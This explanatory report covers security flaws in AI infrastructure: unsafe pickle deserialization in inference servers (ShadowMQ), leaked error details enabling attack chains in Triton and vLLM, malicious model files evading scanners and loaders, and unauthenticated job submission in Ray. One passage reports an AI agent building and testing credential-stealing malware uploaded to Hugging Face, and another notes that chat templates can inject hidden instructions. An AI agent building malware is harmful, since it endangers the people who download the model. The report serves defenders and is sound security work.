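An inference server receives requests, such as a customer's question from a shop's website, and sends back the model's answers. It is usually made up of several programs that pass messages to each other, sometimes across several machines. Some of the worst known flaws in inference servers are in the code that receives these messages, because the developers expected only their own programs to send them.

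### What is inside an inference server

vLLM's architecture overview divides the work among three main kinds of process, or running program. An API server receives requests over the web and prepares the input. An engine core contains the scheduler, which decides which requests to work on next. It also manages the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that spares the server from recomputing the whole conversation for every new word. Worker processes, one for each GPU, do the model's arithmetic. A machine with four GPUs typically runs six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers.

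The number of processes grows quickly when a company runs several copies of a model. With eight GPUs and four copies, each spread over two GPUs, the default settings give 17 processes: four API servers, four engine cores, eight workers and a coordinator that balances the load.

vLLM's API server splits text into tokens, the word fragments that a model works with, and loads any pictures or videos, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Mintlify. It then passes the request to the engine core through ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. Other projects have a similar layout. The *ATOM architecture guide* describes AMD's engine as "inspired by vLLM's architecture", and that engine also connects its processes with ZeroMQ.

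Reading a prompt and writing the answer put different loads on a GPU, so some operators of large installations split the work further by giving the two jobs to different machines, a setup called disaggregated serving. The machines then have to send each other parts of the KV cache.

Data can cross a trust boundary at each of these points:

| Entry point | Who can supply the data | What the server should check |
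|---|---|---|
| Public API | Anyone who can send a request | The type and size of every field |
| Links to pictures and videos | The user, and whoever runs the site at the other end | Where the address leads, including after a redirect |
| Picture and video decoders | Whoever made the file | Whether the contents fit the memory set aside for them |
| Model loader | Whoever made or uploaded the model | Whether the sizes stated in the file match the data |
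| Internal sockets and shared memory | In theory, only the server's own processes | Who sent the message, before unpacking it |

In versions of vLLM before 0.30.0, an ordinary request with a malformed value in one field could crash the engine on some servers that used LMCache, a program that stores and shares the KV cache (The Hacker News, *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely*, 2026).

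The internal sockets are probably the easiest boundary to overlook. A socket is a program's end of a connection. If it listens on a network address and has no authentication, any machine that can reach the address can send it a message. A developer who writes both the scheduler and the worker may miss this because they think of them as two halves of one program.

### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security were examining Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, and noticed how it received messages over ZeroMQ, a messaging library. ZeroMQ delivers a message as plain bytes, which the program has to turn back into something it can use. In Python, ZeroMQ has a convenience function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives the bytes and rebuilds a Python object from them.

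Llama Stack used pickle to read messages from a socket. Pickle data can carry instructions, so whoever writes a message can run code. The socket was open to the network and required no authentication, so anyone who could reach it could take over the process by sending a malicious message. Using pickle might have been tolerable if only Llama Stack's own processes could connect.

Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON, a text format for plain data. The developers of pyzmq, the Python library that contains the function, have also addressed the issue, according to The Hacker News (2025).

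Oligo then looked at other inference servers and found nearly the same code in several of them. It named the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Project | Identifier | Became public | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | Meta replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | Maintainers left the old engine unfixed; the new default engine is not affected |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Version 0.18.2 authenticates messages |
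| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Version 25.6 fixes it, using msgpack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | None at the time | November 2025 | Incomplete fixes at the time; keep internal ports private |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None at the time | November 2025 | No fix at the time; keep internal ports private |

BeyondMachines is the source for the TensorRT-LLM version, and GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability* is the source for the Modular Max version. The Modular Max flaw affected only servers with an experimental cache feature switched on.

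Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but the maintainers wrote in their advisory, "we have decided not to fix this issue". The advisory is reproduced in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source packages. The old engine, V0, had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and a fix would have meant changing a lot of code. Anyone still using V0 across several machines has to rely on a secure network.

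The vLLM flaw was also harder to reach than the one in Llama Stack. In V0, the secondary machines connected to a primary machine and unpickled whatever it sent them. An attacker would have needed to control the primary machine or impersonate it on the network. This was a serious problem if an attacker had already compromised one machine in the cluster, but a stranger could not exploit the flaw just by connecting and sending a message.

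SGLang plainly copied the flawed code, since its vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also traced Modular Max's code to both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence of copying is weaker for Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM. Oligo first noticed the problem in Llama Stack, but doesn't show that any of the other projects took their code from there. Some developers may have made the same mistake independently, since `recv_pyobj()` is the easiest way to receive a Python object over ZeroMQ and, as Oligo notes, documentation rarely warned about it.

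Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet by searching for the bytes that open every ZeroMQ connection. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in real use. But those bytes identify only the messaging library, which many kinds of software use, so the search doesn't show how many servers were vulnerable.

### The pattern returns in 2026

On February 4, 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca Security reported two more flaws of this kind in SGLang. One, CVE-2026-3059, was in the feature that generates images and video. When an operator started this feature, SGLang also opened a ZeroMQ socket on every network interface and unpickled each message it received. The settings included a field for choosing a more private address, but the code ignored it.

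The other flaw, CVE-2026-3060, was in a feature that runs the encoder separately from the rest of the server. The encoder converts pictures and other input into numbers for the model. A different team maintained the feature. While handling the reports, Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC found a third flaw, CVE-2026-3989, in a script that replays saved crash records. To exploit it, an attacker had to get a malicious file onto the machine and wait for somebody to open it with the script.

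SGLang's maintainers did not respond while CERT/CC was coordinating the reports, and the flaws became public in March without a fix. Version 0.5.10 fixes all three, according to CERT/CC's April 7 update to its note.

In October the same mistake turned up in LMCache. Its multiprocess mode runs the cache as a separate server that several vLLM workers can share. One type of message contained pickled data, which the server unpacked before checking the message's type. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, affects versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5. When the security company JFrog disclosed it on October 7, The Hacker News reported that no fix existed. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), published nine days later, reports that version 0.5.6 fixes it.

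Orca and JFrog each gave the network flaws they found a CVSS score of 9.8, but that score assumes an attacker can reach the vulnerable socket. SGLang doesn't open the affected sockets when it serves a text-only model with default settings. LMCache normally listens only on its own machine, so a remote attacker can't connect. However, the project's example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, made it listen on every network interface. JFrog also found that the official container images ran LMCache as root, the account with full control of a system. An operator who followed the project's examples could therefore have exposed LMCache to the network while running it as root.

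OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes an open scheduler socket in another inference engine, KTransformers, in versions up to 0.5.3. Three months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) described what looks like the same socket in versions up to 0.6.3, with a fix in a later code change. Also in 2026, VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* reported unsafe deserialization in the LMDeploy code that connects machines for disaggregated serving, and said that version 0.16.0 fixes it.

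Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) and *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describe more cases of unsafe deserialization in LightLLM and SGLang. The precaution for both is to let only trusted machines connect to the internal ports.

Many of these flaws are in optional features that share a cache or split one job between machines. An earlier vLLM flaw, from March 2025, affected servers that used Mooncake, a system for transferring the KV cache. Version 0.8.0 fixed it, according to OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025). The furniture shop, with one server and a modest number of customers, may never turn on such a feature, but a company with hundreds of GPUs is more likely to need it and has more for an attacker to steal.

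Counting flaws by CWE number can understate how often unsafe deserialization recurs. OffSeq's entry for LMCache lists only CWE-306 (missing authentication), although the fix also removes pickle, so a search for CWE-502 (unsafe deserialization) would miss it.

### Private addresses, authentication and safer formats

A developer can prevent this kind of attack by restricting access to the socket, checking who sent each message, or using a format that cannot carry instructions. Each of these defenses has failed, at least partly, in at least one real server.

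Binding a socket means choosing the network address on which it listens. A socket bound to localhost accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, so an attacker elsewhere can't reach it directly. This is easy and effective when all the processes run on one machine. If they run on several, the operator has to use a private network, and anything on that network can then send messages to the socket. vLLM's *Security* guide calls traffic between machines "insecure by default" and tells operators to isolate the machines.

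Software sometimes listens on more network interfaces than its settings suggest. vLLM gave a private address to TCPStore, a PyTorch component that helps processes find each other. PyTorch used that address only for outgoing connections and listened on every interface. According to the advisory in OSV, PyTorch's developers considered this intentional, so vLLM added its own workaround. An operator can detect this by trying to connect from another machine.

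Authentication helps when a socket has to stay reachable. The TensorRT-LLM fix uses an HMAC, a short code computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes don't match, so an attacker without the key can't forge a valid message. The check must happen before unpickling. LMDeploy checked that each message had the expected type, but only after `recv_pyobj()` had rebuilt the object and run any code in it. An HMAC is also little help if an attacker takes over a machine that holds the key, because that machine can sign a malicious pickle message for the others.

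A data-only format is the most thorough of these remedies. JSON and msgpack can represent numbers, text and lists, but they don't specify which functions the receiving program should call. *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture*, a guide on a personal website, describes vLLM's newer engine as exchanging msgpack messages between the API server and the engine core. A stranger who can connect to the socket may still be able to send false instructions or read cached data, so leaving it open is unwise even with a safer format.

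The message format also has to be data-only throughout. LMCache already used msgpack for its messages, but msgpack lets developers add their own types, and LMCache had added one that it unpacked with pickle. Cullen's proposed patch for SGLang had a similar weakness. It tried msgpack first and fell back to pickle if that failed, so that older components would keep working. An attacker could therefore reach pickle by sending a message that wasn't valid msgpack. Orca considered this acceptable for a while because the patch also bound the socket to localhost, but thought SGLang should eventually replace all of its more than 20 uses of unsafe deserialization.

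LMCache's fix in version 0.5.6 removes pickle, accepts only a fixed list of message types, binds the example installations to localhost and runs its containers without root access.

### A leaked name in Triton

A flaw in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, let an attacker access its internal messages through the public API, without connecting to any internal socket. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, from the security company Wiz, explains how researchers there combined several weaknesses to do this.

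Triton can run models from many frameworks because it hands each request to a backend, a component that runs one kind of model. The Python backend has a C++ part and a separate Python process that runs the model. The two exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write directly. This is faster than sending messages, but any process that has the region's name can try to use it.

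Wiz found that an unusually large request could make the backend run out of room in this region. Triton then returned an error message that included the region's full name. The name was long and random, so an attacker could not realistically have guessed it. On its own, the leak would have looked like a minor bug.

However, Triton also lets a program on the same machine put a large picture in a region of shared memory and give Triton the region's name, instead of sending the picture over the network. Triton did not check whether a name belonged to a user's region or to its own backend, so an attacker could register the leaked name and use ordinary requests to read and change the backend's private memory.

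That memory held pointers, which record where things are in memory, and the messages passing between the two halves of the backend. Wiz saw several ways an attacker without an account could have run code by corrupting the pointers or forging messages, but did not publish the details.

Wiz reported the chain on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA released fixes on August 4. Operators should update both Triton and its Python backend to version 25.07. A server can avoid such a chain by returning a vague error to the user while keeping the details in its own log, and by refusing any request that names an internal region. Either precaution would have stopped this chain, but without the second, an attacker who learned the region's name some other way could still have used it.

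### Fetching and decoding pictures

Many APIs let the user send the web address of a picture, which the server then downloads. LMDeploy's SSRF flaw of April 2026 was in the code that downloads the picture.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attacker who used the flaw on a honeypot, making ten requests in eight minutes. The first gave the address of the cloud metadata service in place of an image's address. Others tried ports on the server itself where databases usually listen. A database doesn't return an image, but the resulting error can be enough to show that something is running on the port. The attacker also had the server contact an outside site to confirm that its requests were going out.

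Between these attempts, the attacker looked up the server's list of API endpoints and tried one meant for managing a cluster. That endpoint could cut the link between two machines that shared the work of answering requests, and it required no authentication by default. Such management functions belong on a private address, separate from the one customers use.

The 13 hours between publication and the first attack are counted from April 21, when the flaw appeared on GitHub's main advisory list. LMDeploy had published it on its own page on April 18, so someone watching that page would have had about three and a half days to update.

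LMDeploy 0.12.3 checks each address and refuses those that lead to private parts of the network. An operator can also make the metadata service harder to abuse by using the newer version of Amazon's service, which requires a token that programs must obtain with a special kind of request. LMDeploy's picture loader could make only ordinary download requests, so it couldn't have obtained one. Sysdig considers requiring the token the most worthwhile single precaution against this class of flaw, and also recommends blocking most outgoing connections from inference servers. The furniture shop could avoid the problem altogether by switching off downloads from links and having customers upload their photographs instead.

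vLLM's media loader had the same class of flaw, according to OSV. vLLM's documentation advises operators to list the sites from which the server may fetch media and to turn off redirects.

A picture can be dangerous to open even if the server has checked the address it came from. Decoders for pictures and video are complicated programs, often written in C or C++, where a mistake can let a file overwrite memory it shouldn't. vLLM relied on decoders from other projects, and the vulnerability CVE-2026-22778 combined two weaknesses in how vLLM handled media. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes a malicious video that caused a decoder to write past the end of its allotted memory.

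To turn such a mistake into RCE, an attacker usually has to know where code and data are in memory. Operating systems place them at random addresses to make this difficult. But when a user sent vLLM an invalid image, the error message included a memory address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, this reduced the possibilities from about four billion to about eight. As in Triton, an overly detailed error message made a much more serious attack practical. A default installation had no authentication, so the attacker needed no account. Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixes the flaw.

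### A false size in a model file

Memory errors can also leak data without letting an attacker run code. Researchers at the data-security company Cyera found one, CVE-2026-7482, in the Ollama code that prepares models, and describe it in *Bleeding Llama* (2026).

An Ollama user can upload a GGUF file and have the server make a new model from it. In doing so, the server can quantize the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. The file contains large blocks of numbers called tensors and states the size of each. Ollama used the stated size without checking it against the amount of data in the file. If a file contained a small tensor but stated a huge size for it, the server read past the end of the data into whatever else was in that part of its memory.

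The extra memory could include other users' conversations, the instructions given to a model, and keys for other services. Ollama wrote what it had read into the new model file. The attacker then sent the file to a machine they controlled by using another normal feature, which uploads finished models to a registry. The attack took three requests and required no login.

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the faulty code was in two files written in Go. Go normally stops a program from reading past the end of a list, but the code probably bypassed that protection to handle large blocks of memory quickly, which is a common reason for doing so in software that deals with models.

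Version 0.17.1 fixes the flaw by comparing the stated size with the real one before quantization starts. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were on the public internet, more than the earlier counts, but this includes servers that had already been updated. Operators who can't update should at least block outside access. Cyera also advises anyone whose vulnerable server was open to the internet to replace the keys and passwords it held, since stolen ones would still work after an update.

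## How can opening a model file run an attacker's code?

Many models are saved in Python's pickle format, and a pickle file is a short program that Python runs to load the model. The ShadowMQ flaws arose because inference servers unpickled messages from the network. An attacker with a malicious model file doesn't need to find an open port, because they can publish the file under an attractive name and wait for somebody to download and open it.

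### A pickle is a small program

Python loads a pickle with a simple stack machine. The stack is a pile of values, and most instructions add something to the top or take something off it. When the program stops, Python returns the value on top. If someone saves the fraction 3/4, for example, the file contains roughly these steps:

| Instruction | What is on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Import the function `Fraction` | `Fraction` |
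| Add the numbers 3 and 4 as a pair | `Fraction`, (3, 4) |
| Call the function with that pair | The fraction 3/4 |
| Stop | Python returns the fraction |

`Fraction` is harmless, but the format doesn't limit which function a file can call. An attacker can write a file that imports a function for running system commands and calls it with their own command. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about this back to 2011.

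A model in Python is an object made up of layers, settings and often classes that a researcher wrote for a single project, as well as numbers. Pickle rebuilds such an object by calling functions, and each class can specify its own, such as one that reads a block of weights from another file. This lets a programmer save almost any object with one line of code. According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), PyTorch made pickle its official format in 2018, and this made it the usual choice across the industry.

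Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Many of these repositories also offered the model in a safer format, so users did not necessarily open the pickle. But the repositories that had only pickle models received more than 400 million downloads a month.

### PyTorch's weights-only loading

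PyTorch's main defence is weights-only loading. The loader still runs the pickle's instructions, but they can import only a short list of functions for rebuilding tensors and other simple values. PyTorch introduced this as an option in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. The user has to get the code that defines the model separately, and that code could be malicious too.

The restriction also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models, and 15.4% contained at least one model that the weights-only loader would reject. Flair, a library for analysing text, needs functions that aren't on PyTorch's list, so its developers turned the protection off in their own loading code. Flair's users may never find out that the protection is off.

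In PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, a flaw in the loader itself let a malicious file run commands even with weights-only loading switched on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 and lists version 2.6.0 as the fix. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, points out in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) that people choose this mode because they know ordinary loading is unsafe.

Zhou later found another flaw, CVE-2026-24747. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the loader applied some instructions to the wrong types of object and didn't check that the stated size of a block of numbers matched the data in the file. A malicious file could use these errors to corrupt memory and perhaps run code without importing a forbidden function. Version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of the operating system as still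 vulnerable.

### Keras safe mode

Keras, another library for building neural networks, mostly avoids pickle. A `.keras` file is an archive containing a JSON description of the model, and Keras rebuilds the model from that description. The main exception is the Lambda layer, which can contain a programmer's own Python code. Safe mode, which is on by default, stops Keras from loading that code.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found three ways around safe mode. The description could name an ordinary Python function where Keras expected a layer, and Keras would call it (CVE-2025-1550). Keras 3.9 fixed this by allowing imports only from trusted modules, most of them its own. The researchers then found that Keras's own functions were enough for an attack, because one of them could turn safe mode off (CVE-2025-9906). Keras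 also silently ignored the safe-mode setting when opening models in the older HDF5 format (CVE-2025-9905). Version 3.11.3 includes fixes for all three and for CVE-2025-49655, another flaw that let a Keras file run code despite safe mode.

Google's security team at first declined to fix the HDF5 problem, telling the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary, but the Keras developers fixed the problem anyway.

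Skops, a library for saving models made with the scikit-learn toolkit, also uses JSON. It shows the user any unfamiliar types in a file and loads the file only if the user approves them. But Digregorio and colleagues found two cases where Skops checked one part of the description and then used another to decide what to run. Version 0.12.0 fixes both. In a third case, a Skops feature that writes documentation for a model silently switched to a pickle-based loader if the file wasn't a valid archive. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to allow this explicitly.

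Keras and Skops had these flaws despite using JSON, because they used text from the file to choose which functions to call. This gave the file's author much the same power as a pickle would.

The name "safe mode" probably gives users too much confidence. Digregorio and colleagues showed two versions of a Keras script, identical except for this setting, to 53 people who had loaded or shared models. The average comfort rating rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, but the difference is large.

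### What model scanners miss

A model scanner inspects a file before anyone loads it. Most scanners check the file against a denylist of functions known to be dangerous. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models and displays the most severe result.

With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded working attacks for their six flaws several weeks after the details became public. Hugging Face labelled both attacks in Skops's own format "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format. It also labelled Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer "Unsafe". People who see enough of these false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

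A denylist is also hard to complete, because Python has a huge number of libraries and many of their functions can run code indirectly. Liu and colleagues found 133 functions that an attacker could use in place of the well-known dangerous ones, and 89% of these got past the best of four scanners. They also found 22 routes by which five common libraries load pickle data, some through archives or compressed files. All four scanners missed 19 of these routes. The researchers reported their findings, and several of the affected developers acknowledged them.

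Known attacks on Hugging Face are rare compared with the number of scanner warnings. By April 2025, Protect AI had flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to a Hugging Face report cited by Digregorio and colleagues. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a researcher called Root0ne scanned all 3.27 million public repositories in November 2026 and found five malicious ones. Most warnings therefore probably concern risky features rather than attacks. But Root0ne's scan could find only attacks it recognised, so there may be more malicious repositories.

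### Fitting the rules to the library

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, replaces PyTorch's single list of permitted functions with a separate list for each library. To make each list, it reads the library's source code, starting with the class that represents a model, and works out which other classes and functions a saved model of that kind could need. This takes less than 30 seconds per library. When someone loads a model, PickleBall blocks any class or function that isn't on the list.

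When PickleBall reads the code in advance, it can miss a function that a harmless model needs. So if a file refers to a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall puts a dummy object in its place and continues. It stops with an error only if something tries to use the dummy. This way, models can still load if they contain leftover training records that nobody uses afterwards.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. They compared it with PyTorch's loader and two scanners: ModelScan, which reads the model file, and ModelTracer, which loads it and monitors what it does.

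| Tool | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

PickleBall accepted 79.8% of the harmless models, and weights-only loading accepted 62.3%. The test probably understates how practical weights-only loading usually is. All 95 harmless models that weights-only loading rejected came from four libraries, and in the larger survey it had trouble with only 15.4% of repositories. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95 models. It did worst on YOLOv11, a popular library for recognising objects in pictures, where it loaded 15 of 51. Five of the 16 libraries needed manual edits to their source code before PickleBall could analyse them.

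The perfect score on malicious models is less conclusive. The researchers took 82 of the 84 models from Hugging Face, where scanners had already identified them, and made the other two to evade scanners. None was designed to defeat a list of permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do harm by combining permitted functions, although they knew of no such attack.

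*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) evaded ten scanners and four model-sharing sites, and also got past PyTorch's weights-only loading. The paper calls its attack the first to get past weights-only loading, though Zhou had already done so with CVE-2025-32434. Its strongest technique works because these defences check a component's name but not whether the component is genuine. The paper recommends checking the Python installation for tampering. PickleBall also relies on names, so the same kind of attack would be an obvious one to try on it.

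### Formats that hold only data

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, leaves out the instructions. A file starts with a header that lists each tensor and its position and can hold some descriptive text, and the rest is numbers. Safetensors has since joined the PyTorch Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*. GGUF, released in 2023, stores tensors and settings in a similar way and is popular for running language models on ordinary computers.

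A loader for one of these formats still has to treat the sizes and positions in the file as untrusted. Cyera found a flaw in Ollama, since fixed, that an attacker could exploit with just a GGUF file that gave a false tensor size and contained no code.

Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an early audit of safetensors, found that the library accepted files with extra bytes after the tensors. An attacker could make a file that was valid in two formats, and two programs might read it as different models. A reviewer could then approve one model while the server ran the other. A loader can prevent this by rejecting any file with bytes that the header doesn't account for.

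GGUF files were similarly used in November 2026. According to Faisal, two of the malicious models in Root0ne's scan had an 11-megabyte Windows program hidden after the last tensor. The loader doesn't run a program stored there, but an attacker can conveniently keep malicious software there until something else on the machine extracts and starts it.

### Code that comes with the model

Weights are useless without code that specifies how to combine them. For well-known designs, that code is already in a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers. A researcher who invents a new design has to publish the code with the weights, or every user would have to write it themselves. Transformers runs such code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts, whatever format the weights are in.

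Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, analysed about 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model-sharing sites. Because so many legitimate models need the option that allows custom code to run, users can easily get into the habit of switching it on.

On November 24, 2026, somebody uploaded a credential-stealing program to Hugging Face, disguised as a version of Meta's Llama model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises an investigation by JFrog, reports that the settings file directed Transformers to the attacker's code, which ran before the loader read any weights. An AI agent had built the model and tested it on its own machine, so the first credentials stolen and published were the agent's own. A later upload from the same account contained no weights, and Hugging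 Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

`trust_remote_code` is off by default, which stops this kind of attack if the option works properly. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that bypassed it. Transformers can download optimised code for one part of a model's calculations, and an internal setting determined which code it used. But Transformers copied every setting from the model's `config.json` file, including this one, without checking which ones an outsider should control. A malicious file could therefore make Transformers download and run the attacker's code without checking `trust_remote_code`. Version 5.3.0 fixes the flaw.

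Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix, but far fewer machines were at risk. The attack also needed an optional package called `kernels`, which had about 1.7 million downloads in that time, and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected, while Pluto puts the start at 4.56.0. The slow uptake of the fix is more worrying, since vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after its release.

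Other code has had trouble enforcing the same choice. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers 5.2.0 that let a downloaded configuration override the user's refusal to run custom code when loading LightGlue, a model that matches points between pictures. Only the user should be able to make this decision. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three July 2026 CVEs in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, also involved bypassing the safeguard against custom code. The basic precaution for both libraries is to load models only from trusted publishers.

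The CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes another flaw, which was still unpatched at publication in September. It is one of the flaws in which a program acts before checking for consent. CERT/CC advises users to avoid custom text-generation code from untrusted repositories and to clear the library's cache of downloaded code regularly.

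### Settings and templates that can run code

Some libraries need more elaborate settings than the usual model file can hold, and use a tool called Hydra to turn a settings file into Python objects. The settings name a class, and Hydra creates an object of that class. But Hydra accepts the name of any function as well, and calls it with arguments from the same file. Palo Alto Networks found three libraries that passed settings from downloaded models straight to Hydra:

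| Library | Purpose | Where the settings came from | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | Building speech and language models | A settings file inside the model archive | Version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304) |
| Uni2TS (Salesforce) | Forecasting | `config.json` beside the weights | Update of July 31, 2025 (CVE-2026-22584) |
| FlexTok (Apple and EPFL, a Swiss university) | Processing images | `config.json`, or the header of the safetensors file | Update of June 2025 |

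Uni2TS and FlexTok worked only with safetensors files. The format worked as intended, storing only harmless numbers and a text header, but the libraries used the header text to choose which function to run. Palo Alto Networks had seen no attacks using these flaws by December 2025. It found that almost 50 of more than 100 Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face relied on Hydra, though not necessarily in an unsafe way.

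Hydra's developers responded by adding a warning to the documentation and a denylist of dangerous function names. Palo Alto Networks found the denylist easy to evade because the same function can have several names. NVIDIA's fix for NeMo is more thorough. It checks the name against a list of permitted packages, then imports the object and checks that it is one of the expected kinds before using it.

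Chat templates, which GGUF files can include, can also run an attacker's code. The LiteLLM flaw from the first section, CVE-2024-2952, is an early example. Even a sandboxed template can add hidden instructions to every conversation, so templates are worth reading before use. Faisal reports that Root0ne found poisoned templates among the malicious models.

### What a safe loader would have to guarantee

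A safe loader would accept only numbers and text from a downloaded model, and would never let the model determine which function runs. It would check all sizes and positions listed in the model file against the actual file before using them. It would apply the same protections to the settings, the chat template and any older format it still accepts. Only the user could allow outside code, and the loader would check for that permission before downloading any.

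A safetensors file comes closest to being safe to open when a well-maintained library already includes the model's code and `trust_remote_code` is off. The recent flaws in Transformers show that the library can still make loading the file unsafe, so it needs regular updates. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, limits each model to a fixed set of mathematical operations. According to Digregorio and colleagues, scikit-learn's documentation describes ONNX as the most secure option, but it can't represent every model and is better suited to running models than training them. GGUF also works for model designs already built into the program that loads the file, as long as that program checks sizes and handles templates safely.

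In PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, weights-only loading is much safer than opening an ordinary pickle. It is still less safe than a data-only format, because it runs instructions from the file and relies on an allowlist to keep them harmless. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* states that "PyTorch models are programs" and recommends distributing the weights separately from the code.

If the furniture shop wants a model that is available only as a pickle, it can open the file on an isolated machine with no cloud keys, customer data or internet access, and save the weights as safetensors. Malicious code in the pickle could still tamper with the converted weights, but loading them on the shop's server would not run the pickle's instructions.

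## How do flaws arise in training clusters and experiment trackers?

Training clusters are built to run programs that engineers submit, so an attacker who can reach the submission interface can often submit one too. An attacker using a malicious model file, by contrast, has to find a way to make software run code. Experiment trackers are more like ordinary web software. They let users choose where to save files and which web addresses the software contacts, and many of the known flaws let users choose locations or addresses that should be off limits.

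### What a cluster scheduler does

Suppose the furniture shop's engineers want to train their model with 20 different settings and compare the results. On one machine this might take a month, so they rent ten and install Ray on all of them. One machine, the head node, keeps track of which processors and GPUs are free. An engineer submits a job, which is a command to run, usually with some code files. The job splits into smaller tasks as it runs, and Ray sends each task to a machine with enough free capacity and collects the results.

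Code therefore has to travel between machines. Ray packs up Python functions and data with cloudpickle, a relative of pickle that can also store functions a programmer has only just written. According to Ray's *Security* guide, anyone can run code on the cluster if they can reach its ports for submitting jobs, for interactive work or for the dashboard, a web page for monitoring and managing the machines. An attacker who can reach one of these ports doesn't need to find a bug, because Ray is designed to run the code it receives.

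Ray doesn't isolate jobs from one another. It doesn't restrict what each developer can do, and the guide recommends separate clusters for work that needs isolation. A stranger's job could therefore interfere with everyone else's.

PyTorch's distributed RPC (remote procedure call) feature works on the same principle. It lets one training process call a function on another and get the result back. In CVE-2024-5480, the receiving process did not check which function the sender had requested, so a sender could call one of Python's built-in functions for running code instead of a training step. The precaution is to run this feature only on a network restricted to the training machines. Even then, an attacker who takes over one worker can probably take over the rest.

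### ShadowRay

In 2023, the security researcher Sierra Haex and Protect AI's Dan McInerney found several serious flaws in Ray in less than an hour, according to Protect AI's *ShadowRay*. Haex found the worst, which was that Ray accepted jobs without a login from anyone who could connect. Ray's developers soon fixed most of the other flaws but left this one because they intend Ray only for closed networks. People still disagree about whether it counts as a vulnerability. OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) lists it as CVE-2023-48022, with a CVSS score of 9.8.

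Attackers were using the flaw by the end of that year. Oligo Security made the campaign public in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on other people's clusters and stole passwords and data from them. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by a different group. Oligo discovered the campaign in November 2025, but it may have started as early as September 2024.

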